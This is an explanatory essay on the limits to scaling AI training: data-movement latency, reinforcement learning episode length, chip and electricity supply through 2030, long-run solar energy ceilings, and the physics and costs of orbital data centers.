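Larger models can use larger batches, but researchers disagree about how much larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that it grows faster, roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. For a model with 15 trillion parameters, their formula gives a batch of about 110 million tokens. Epoch AI calculated that growth at this rate would raise the softer limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A still more optimistic rule from DeepSeek would raise it to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

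These estimates differ by a factor of about 100,000 because of one empirical relationship, and the studies behind them used models far smaller than the ones the estimates describe. Epoch AI suspects that the leading companies have better measurements and keep them private.

### The forecast two years later

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that training runs would reach the limit in about three years, which implies late 2027. They used a round figure of 10^28 FLOP for the limit. If the limit is 2 × 10^28 FLOP, it was 400 times the largest known run, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10^25. Closing that gap at 4 to 5x a year would take about four years.

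Epoch AI now lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or one-fortieth of the softer limit. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 5x a year, the largest runs would reach that limit in late 2027, 2.3 years after Grok 4's release.

The published record has not kept up with that rate, however. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) listed Grok 4 as the largest model in September 2025, and Grok 4 still held the record a year later. Companies keep the compute of most new models secret, so larger runs may well have taken place. A LessWrong discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* includes an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud, based on the chips each company probably had. If that is right, runs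 in early 2026 were still at one-twentieth of the limit, and growth of 5x a year would reach it in early 2028.

Growth has slowed partly because companies have put their compute to other uses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a large run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

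The size of data centers also points to 2028 or later. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 such runs in roughly three months, the time GPT-4 took to train. At roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. Even that would fall slightly short of the softer limit.

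Meanwhile, the limit has probably risen. Nvidia's newer racks join 72 GPUs with NVLink, while the simulated H100 machines joined eight. In The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in such racks. Larger groups of fast-linked GPUs should bring the limit closer to the 4 × 10^29 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for unlimited NVLink. But the new GPUs also do arithmetic faster, which tends to lower the limit, as it did with the H100.

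The softer limit also grows with the square of training time, so longer runs would raise it further. But Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Since 2018, longer training has provided about a third of the growth in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to accept slower growth in compute or add chips faster, and adding chips makes data movement a problem.

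Developers might also spread a training run over several sites. Data parallelism suits this best because it needs only one exchange per update. A signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in five milliseconds, so the delay is a smaller problem than the amount of data. If two sites trained a model with 15 trillion parameters, each would have to receive about 15 trillion numbers for every update. With batches of 4 million tokens, finishing the run in three months would allow only a tenth of a second per update. The sites could exchange results less often, but they would then work part of the time from different versions of the model, and it might learn less from each token.

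### Reinforcement learning

The latency wall applies to models that learn from existing text, where every token of a batch is available at the start. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. It has to write each attempt, or episode, one token at a time, and sometimes wait for a program to run before it can continue. If each update needs a fresh episode, then

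number of updates ≤ t_train / length of an episode

Three months allows about 130,000 updates if an episode lasts a minute, 2,160 if it lasts an hour, and 90 if it lasts a day. More chips can run more episodes at once, but they can't make one long episode much shorter. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Nesov notes that slow episodes lead to larger batches and leave time for fewer updates in a few months.

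Reinforcement learning therefore has its own serial-time limit, which could take effect in runs far smaller than 10^28 FLOP but is easier to get around. Developers can start episodes at different times and update the model whenever some finish. The model then learns partly from episodes produced by an older version, which usually works if that version isn't too old. Faster memory would also help, since a GPU must read the model's parameters again for each new token. The formula doesn't determine how many updates a model needs. If a few hundred very informative ones were enough, even day-long episodes might be practical.

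### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods of running models at low numerical precision, thinks that data movement will soon end AI's rapid progress. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but improve data movement much less. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. He claims that designers could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP per second, but that its memory could never supply data fast enough to keep up.

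He concludes that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. In his view, their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and the later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers accepts that larger training runs produce better models, but he argues that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. Until recently, he says, better GPUs supplied those resources at roughly constant cost. If GPUs stop improving, developers have to pay for the whole exponential increase. He thinks scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it becomes physically infeasible.

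Good evidence supports his point about memory. In the specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list, 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's eight-GPU machines became about eight times faster between the V100 of 2017 and the H100, while memory bandwidth grew less than fourfold. Designers also can't keep halving the size of numbers once they have reached 4 bits.

The claim about 2018 is harder to accept. The eightfold gain in arithmetic speed did not come from smaller number formats, although the machines also became more expensive. Genewein and colleagues assume that computation per dollar still grows 1.5x a year. Energy efficiency has also improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while its power use rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.7 times as much computing per watt in two years.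 Dettmers could attribute all of this to one-off features, but then his forecast depends on engineers finding no more of them.

Dan Fu published a reply a week later. Fu is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, which sells AI computing. His main argument, as Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes it, is that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent utilization, and finished models often run at less than 10 percent. He also argues that the models of 2025 were a poor guide to what hardware could do, because developers had trained them on older chips and the first clusters of more than 100,000 new chips had yet to produce results.

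Fu's figure of 20 percent utilization leaves room for at most a fivefold gain, and no large run comes close to full utilization. Doubling utilization to 40 percent would equal about five months of growth at the recent rate of 5x a year. Much of the waste comes from the problem Dettmers describes, chips sitting idle until data arrives, and better software can recover some of that time. Fu's other argument matters more, because new clusters can add far more compute than better software can recover from old ones.

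GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fits Fu's prediction if Huang's account of its training is accurate. Huang has an interest in saying so, since his company sold the chips and has invested $30 billion in OpenAI. The Next Web reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent when run with the organizers' standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's. OpenAI also claimed the best results so far on a set of research-level mathematics problems. AI progress did not stop in the nine months after Dettmers wrote his essay, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's improvement came from new hardware and how much from better training methods.

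Dettmers's two-year forecast about scaling runs until December 2027, so it could still come true. His claim about AGI is even further from being tested. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he expects robots to remain limited because data from the physical world costs too much to collect. Scores on puzzle benchmarks are not evidence for or against that claim. In January 2026 he also wrote that agents should produce more than 90 percent of all code and text, so he does not dismiss present AI.

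## Electricity and chip supply this decade

A company that has solved its data-movement problems still needs enough chips for a training run and enough electricity to power them. Shortages of either are practical bottlenecks, but factories and power lines take years to build, so a training run that starts in 2028 can use only what exists by then.

### From training compute to power

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. Its estimate of the power required starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each H100 draws 700 watts. The servers and network around it roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster therefore needed 27 megawatts (MW).

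Six more years of growth would multiply Llama's training compute by about 5,000, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Power would grow much less. Chips had been doing 1.28x as much computing per watt each year, or about 4x over the period. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the work per watt. Training runs had also been getting 20 percent longer every year, which would make them about three times as long by 2030. The power needed is then

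27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

which Epoch AI rounds to 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The factor of 3 for longer runs only spreads the same energy consumption over more months. If runs stayed as short as Llama's 72 days, they would need 17 GW. The efficiency factor now looks too low, since Epoch AI's more recent estimate is a gain of 40 percent a year. Six years at that rate would bring the requirement down to about 3 GW.

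*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a newer work from the same organization, gives a higher figure. It projects that training a leading model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade, because the power required has roughly doubled every year. Much of the difference comes from the higher starting point. Grok 4 trained in 2025 on 200,000 chips, which would draw 340 MW at 1,700 watts each. Five doublings would bring that to 11 GW.

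### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. It made two estimates for power, one for a single campus and one for a company training across several sites.

| Constraint | Supply available to one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
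| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The ranges are 80 percent confidence intervals, and an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the amount used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit on larger runs and chip production the second.

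The estimate for a training run spread across several sites starts with the United States' data-center capacity in 2024, about 40 GW. Growth of 15 percent a year would raise that to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share, about 8 GW, to one run.

Companies also compete for chips. The run would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents for six months, so if one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must be about 100 million. In 2024, packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips use were much scarcer than the capacity to make the processors themselves. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected that year would use only about 5 percent of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures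 them.

### The forecast in 2026

The projection for power already looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide, a large share of them in the United States, reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, which the 2024 study had projected for the United States alone in 2030. Drawing 30 GW nonstop would use about 260 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, just under 1 percent of the world's roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity generation. Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028, and Ostrovsky calculates that demand from US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by 2030 if it keeps growing at its present rate. Both figures describe how much power companies want, and they may get less.

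The largest single site is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* identifies it as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. In September 2026 Epoch AI put its capacity at about 946 MW, counting only the computing equipment. The 6 GW estimate for the 2030 run includes cooling and power distribution. Without them it is about 5 GW, so Colossus 2 has roughly a fifth of the capacity the run would need.

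Since mid-2024 the record for a single site has doubled every ten months. If that continued, the time to reach 5 GW would be

10 months × log₂(5 / 0.946) ≈ 24 months

which means September 2028, well before 2030. Epoch AI has also found that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months. The two rates fit together, because a site whose computing grows 3.3x a year and whose power grows 2.3x must be getting about 40 percent more computing out of each watt.

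The extrapolation is fragile because it extends a trend of fewer than three doublings by almost as many again, and the sites under construction may not keep up. The trend requires a site of about 3 GW by early 2028, but Ostrovsky reports that the first phase of a large Meta data center should come online around then at 1.7 GW. OpenAI's Stargate project aims for more than 9 GW by 2029, but across seven US sites, and only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

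Grid connection is the most obvious thing that could break the trend. In the 2024 study, new transmission lines typically took about ten years, and new power plants waited an average of five years for a connection. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24–30 months before the AI build-out, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The article also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-center connections.

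Companies can avoid the grid by generating power on site, usually with gas. Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way. But gas turbines also have long waiting lists, and they can make a site unpopular. After xAI installed turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, University of Tennessee researchers found that nearby neighborhoods had a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. People also oppose data centers because of electricity bills. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Such opposition can lead local governments and regulators to stop a project even if it would be technically easy to build.

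Money might also run out. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that cumulative capital spending on generative AI could reach $2.35 trillion by 2030 in its most aggressive scenario. If investors lost confidence in AI revenue, construction could slow long before the power ran out.

Chip supply has grown roughly as the 2024 study expected. Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025. To reach 100 million by the end of 2030, the total has to grow 46 percent a year, and the study projected growth in production of between 30 and 100 percent. Memory is a weak point. Manufacturers eased the HBM shortage partly by converting lines that made ordinary memory, which made ordinary memory scarce by 2026.

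### Is power the binding constraint?

A constraint is binding if relaxing it alone would let AI computing grow faster. In CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling on American Innovation*, Maryam Cope calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". She proposes Watt's Law as a rule of thumb, not a law of physics: AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, measured in tokens per joule. As evidence, she cites ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and has told investors that energy use could cap training.

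Watt's Law is a useful reminder that a company short of power should worry about wasting it, but it isn't evidence that power is scarce. The output of any machine equals the power it receives times what it does with each unit of energy, and this would be true even if electricity were free and chips were impossible to buy. A second paper, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, has a more useful idea, "speed-to-power", or how fast a proposed data center can get electricity. This turns the claim that power is scarce into a claim about waiting times, for which there is good evidence.

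Four Epoch AI researchers, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain, took the opposite side in December 2025, arguing in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The central reason, as Ostrovsky gives it, is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power, even at a high price.

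The prices in the 2024 study support this. At $30,000 each, H100s cost roughly $17,000 per kilowatt of power they needed. A gas power plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Even a company that paid for an entire plant with carbon capture, and for the electricity at twice the cost of generating it, would add only about 20 percent to its hardware bill. By 2030 this would be closer to 40 percent, because computing per dollar improves faster than computing per watt.

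For a data center, delay costs far more than electricity. A gigawatt of H100s would cost about $17 billion. If the chips stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $3.5 billion, nearly four times the price of a one-gigawatt gas plant without carbon capture. Companies therefore have good reason to pay for generators, batteries or remote sites rather than wait for a grid connection, and some propose putting data centers in orbit.

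Electricity supply can also respond quickly to prices. The magazine Works in Progress describes how this happened in Texas, where maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. As the new panels increased supply at midday, the price of power at 1 pm fell from 93 percent to 39 percent of the price in the most expensive hour. This concentration of supply at midday is a difficulty for data centers, because training runs also need electricity at night.

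The grid has considerable unused capacity because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centers could free up 76 GW by cutting 0.25 percent of their annual consumption during those hours, the equivalent of shutting a single site down completely for 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Duke University report that puts the total at roughly 100 GW, with no new power plants or transmission lines. The lost computing time would hardly matter, but it is hard to make a large training run slow down on command and to persuade a utility to rely on it. Ostrovsky observes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

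China's power companies installed more than a terawatt of generating capacity in a decade, close to total US capacity. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei uses its own Ascend chips there, and US export controls keep the most advanced Nvidia chips out of China. More electricity would do little for a company that can't get those chips.

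CSIS and Epoch AI therefore mostly describe different time horizons. For an American company with chips on order and no grid connection, power is the binding constraint this year. Over five years, chip production may be harder to expand than power supply, which the 2024 study suggested "may be more malleable". Many companies can build power plants, but very few can make or package advanced chips. The United States added about 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010.

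### Aschenbrenner's gigawatts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI would soon exceed human ability. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. A critique in the magazine Nautilus that month questioned whether there would be enough energy for such growth.

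Aschenbrenner's forecast has been nearly right so far, since Colossus 2, at 946 MW, is close to the gigawatt he predicted for 2026. His later figures imply that power grows 3.2x a year, but the power of the largest single site has been growing 2.3x a year. At that rate, a site would reach 10 GW in mid-2029 and 100 GW in early 2032, about one and two years later than he predicted, respectively.

Energy is a much stronger objection to a 100 GW cluster than to a 10 GW one. Average US generation was 477 GW in 2023, so a single 100 GW cluster would use a fifth of it. Even so, gas plants for 100 GW would cost about $90 billion at the prices above, compared with about $1.7 trillion for the chips, and the country could build the plants in four years at the pace of the 2000s. An energy shortage could easily delay Aschenbrenner's forecast by several years, but it gives little reason to think a cluster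 of that size is impossible.

### Ord's million-fold step

Forum posts credit Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, with a more dramatic claim: that one more equal step of progress through reinforcement learning would need several times the world's electricity. He did make such a calculation. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), asks how much extra reinforcement learning would improve a model as much as the jump from one GPT generation to the next. He reasons as follows:

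1. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.
2. Two earlier studies found that a model needs roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute to get the same benefit.
3. In OpenAI's published charts, reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude as inference to produce the same gain. Three orders become six, or a factor of 1,000,000.

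The third step relies mainly on scores in AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score of OpenAI's o1 model from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

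Ord estimates that developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold by late 2025. They could do this because reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that it hardly affected the total. Grok 4 seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the rest of its training. Increasing its reinforcement learning tenfold would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and increasing it a million-fold would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. He illustrates that increase by imagining xAI replacing each of Grok 4's 200,000 GPUs with five data centers the size of the original, and using five years of the world's electricity to train the model.

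The energy figure is a reasonable rough estimate. Ostrovsky says training Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If that includes all forms of energy, at about 80,000 kilowatt-hours per person, the run used about 320 gigawatt-hours. A million such runs would use 320,000 terawatt-hours, more than ten years of the world's electricity. Finishing them in three months would take more than 40 times the output of all the world's power plants.

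Better chips alone could not make such a run practical. Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could become at most 207 times as efficient as an H100, which would cut Ord's figure from five years of world electricity to about nine days' worth, still an impractical amount. Relying on growth in spending would also be slow, since training compute growing at 5x a year would take 8.6 years to increase a million-fold.

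The factor of a million is much less certain than the arithmetic that follows it, because small changes in the exponents change it greatly. If reinforcement learning took 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference, instead of twice as many, the factor would fall from 1,000,000 to about 32,000, and the requirement would fall from five years of world electricity to two months. Ord's exponents come from a few models and benchmarks, and one of the studies he uses for the second step measured programs that play board games. He also assumes that developers will keep using methods about as inefficient as those of 2025. A better way to learn from each attempt could reduce the electricity required.

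Ord's conclusion is narrower than the forum version suggests. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of the essay, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. In the later version, he allows for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, he expects most further gains from this method to come from letting models reason for longer. The extra electricity would then go into answering questions, and companies would pay for it with each question.

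## Energy beyond today's grid, on Earth and in orbit

Power shortages can delay AI projects for years, but far more energy could eventually become available than AI uses now. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and suggested that this share could rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent. They also thought that solar power on Earth could raise humanity's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two increases gives 300,000 times more power for chips, or roughly five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output from space would add another nine.

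### The sunlight available on Earth

People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, counting fuel as well as electricity, so 3,000 times as much is 6 × 10^16 watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,361 watts per square meter, which comes to 1.7 × 10^17 watts over the disc facing the Sun. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 percent of that, and the planet absorbs the other 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Using 3,000 times as much power would therefore take half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Panels that convert a quarter of the light into electricity could not supply that much even if they covered the entire planet.

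Counting only land gives a more realistic ceiling. A good solar site could average about 40 watts of electricity per square meter over day and night. At that rate, covering all the world's land would yield 6 × 10^15 watts, or 300 times present energy use, so the factor of 3,000 looks about one order of magnitude too high.

The total of five OOMs holds up better, because solar panels deliver electricity while most of today's energy use is fuel. If panels covered all land and AI got 30 percent of their output, it would have 1.8 × 10^15 watts, about 60,000 times the 30 GW its data centers had reached by late 2025. But nobody will cover every farm, forest and city with panels. Covering 5 percent of the land would give AI, at the same 30 percent share, about 3,000 times its present power, or 3.5 OOMs.

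### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground, although a dark panel on pale sand absorbs somewhat more. Nuclear fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed inside atoms, so all of it adds to the Earth's heat.

Present energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square meter, which would eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. Nuclear plants producing 100 times present energy use would have a similar effect without emitting greenhouse gas. At 3,000 times present use, the planet would have to radiate 50 percent more heat than it does now. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth's average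 radiating temperature of 255 K would have to increase by a factor of 1.5^(1/4), a rise of about 27°C, before any feedback from melting ice or extra water vapor.

The need to radiate heat away is a theoretical limit, but the 100-fold ceiling also depends on how much warming people would accept. The ceiling still leaves AI plenty of room to grow, since 30 percent of the energy it allows would be about 20,000 times what AI data centers use today. If energy use doubled every year, it would rise 100-fold in less than seven years.

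### How fast supply could grow

Forethought researchers argue that annual doubling is plausible once AI can run the physical economy, and they call the result an industrial explosion. At first AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the work, including building more robots and factories. Very small, fast-reproducing machines might come last.

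The researchers have two rough reasons for expecting the first robot economy to double in about a year. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their factories and equipment. If the sector produced only more factories and equipment, it would double in about two years, and the researchers expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less. They also calculate that a humanoid robot doing a productive worker's job could pay for its own construction in about five months, but they extend this to around a year to allow for complications.

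They expect growth to speed up as production improves, perhaps to doublings in days or weeks, because fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, since nobody knows whether the analogy holds for machines. The argument also assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, that owners reinvest most output in more machines, and that neither governments nor scarce materials stop the growth.

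Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate from engineering how fast the energy supply could grow. Epoch AI could think of no other public work that combines a detailed engineering design with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder starts from energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If all its output went into building more of the same system, the supply would double in 0.69 times the payback time.

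Today's solar farms take about a year to pay back their energy, mainly because their panels have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's design needs to last only one. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, with two very thin layers of light-absorbing crystals called perovskites, and robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometers of power line, each watt of average output takes 0.9 megajoules to build:

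900,000 joules / 1 watt = 900,000 seconds ≈ 10.4 days

After also accounting for the energy factories need and the time materials spend in furnaces and chemical baths, Binder gets a doubling time of about 16 days. Even with delays of up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain, his designs double in a month or less.

At 16 days per doubling, energy supply could grow 300-fold in a little over four months, by which time solar panels would cover all the world's land. This shows that energy payback is a weak constraint, but it isn't a forecast. The design needs abundant robot labor, perovskite cells that nobody yet makes at this scale, and a battery catalyst that works for a year, although tests have so far lasted only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, five times present energy use, unless producers extracted iodine from seawater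 and found a cell that doesn't need cesium. Binder also thinks robots and chips could be harder to multiply than solar panels because their supply chains are longer.

He estimates much slower growth when he starts from existing industry. Even with full automation, he finds that energy production could not double within two years and would take about four, because the economy would first have to build more of the factories that make machines. The second doubling would take about half as long. Forethought's summary of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), gives a doubling time of roughly a year for a whole economy that has already expanded those factories. A forum user who reposted the interview commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

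### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to collect solar power above the atmosphere and use it there. A satellite that follows the line between day and night gets almost continuous sunlight, needs few batteries and avoids the queue for a grid connection. According to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates three to five times as much as a panel at a good site on the ground.

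Google's Project Suncatcher envisions clusters of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of a central point. Beals (2026) announced the first test launch on October 1 in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar panels, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single H100 chip in 2025 and hopes to build large stations from modules of about 40 MW each.

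SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to one million data-center satellites, and the FCC approved the request on November 25 (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). The company aims to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027 (Wall, *Green light for Starmind*, 2026).

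In its application, SpaceX described the constellation as a "first step" toward a Kardashev II civilization, one that uses the full power of its star. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* puts each satellite's peak power at 250 kilowatts. A million of them would have a combined peak power of 250 gigawatts, about eight times the capacity of all AI data centers in late 2025, but less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output.

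### Cooling in a vacuum

People often object that a data center in space would overheat, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. It can still radiate heat, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law says how much:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the power radiated, A the radiating area and T the temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8, and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. A flat panel with an emissivity of 0.9 that radiates from both sides gives these figures, before counting any heat it absorbs:

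| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter of panel | Panel area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 830 W | 1.2 km² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 1,210 W | 0.83 km² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 1,910 W | 0.52 km² |

Hotter radiators can be much smaller, but without a heat pump they can't be hotter than the chips they cool. Forethought notes that modern chips slow down at around 83 to 85°C, and that the coolant has to be cooler than that, perhaps 40 to 60°C. The row for 330 K (57°C) therefore uses a more realistic temperature than 370 K (97°C), at which Elon Musk says GPUs can operate.

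SpaceX's published design looks optimistic by this standard. Each satellite has 110 square meters of two-sided radiators, which would have to run at about 386 K (113°C) to shed 250 kilowatts. At 330 K they could shed only 133 kilowatts. SpaceX would need to run the chips hotter, use heat pumps or keep average power well below the peak.

Radiators in orbit have to be larger because they also absorb heat. Turning them edge-on to the Sun avoids most direct sunlight, but they still receive heat from the Earth. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that radiating one megawatt of heat at 350 K takes about 1,500 square meters of surface in the ideal case. His full design for a megawatt of computing uses 2,500 square meters, because it also has to handle absorbed heat and the satellite's own power needs. The same design needs 5,640 square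 meters of solar panels, so anyone who can launch the panels can probably launch the radiators.

The solar array could also serve as the radiator. A flat plate near the Earth that faces the Sun, and absorbs and emits equally well, settles at about 331 K (58°C), since it absorbs sunlight on one side and radiates heat from both. Using the plate's electricity to run chips inside it doesn't change this temperature, because the energy becomes heat in the plate either way. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes such a design, with the chips between the solar cells and the radiator.

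The radiators' weight is a more serious concern than their area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, while Forethought expects about 175 from carbon-fiber panels, which nobody has yet flown at this scale. With the lighter panels, cooling would account for 2 to 5 percent of total cost, less than on Earth. With the space station's technology, cooling would add over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram.

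### Launch, repair and networking

Google concluded that computing in space is "not precluded by fundamental physics", as quoted by 9to5Google, and the cooling calculation supports this. The remaining objections concern technology limits and practical bottlenecks, and the largest is launch cost.

Turyshev estimates that satellites would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Musk assumes 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev finds that at about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, satellites can compete with infrastructure on the ground only if building and launching them costs a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, excluding communications and operations. The Free Press Journal puts the price of launch alone at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram.

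Forethought estimates what a gigawatt of computing would cost over five years, including $25.6 billion for the chips and other computing hardware:

| Scenario | Cost |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

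The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware. A price of $100 requires each stage of SpaceX's Starship rocket to fly about ten times. In November 2026 the launch tower caught a returning Starship whose booster had exploded the day before, according to the Los Angeles Times.

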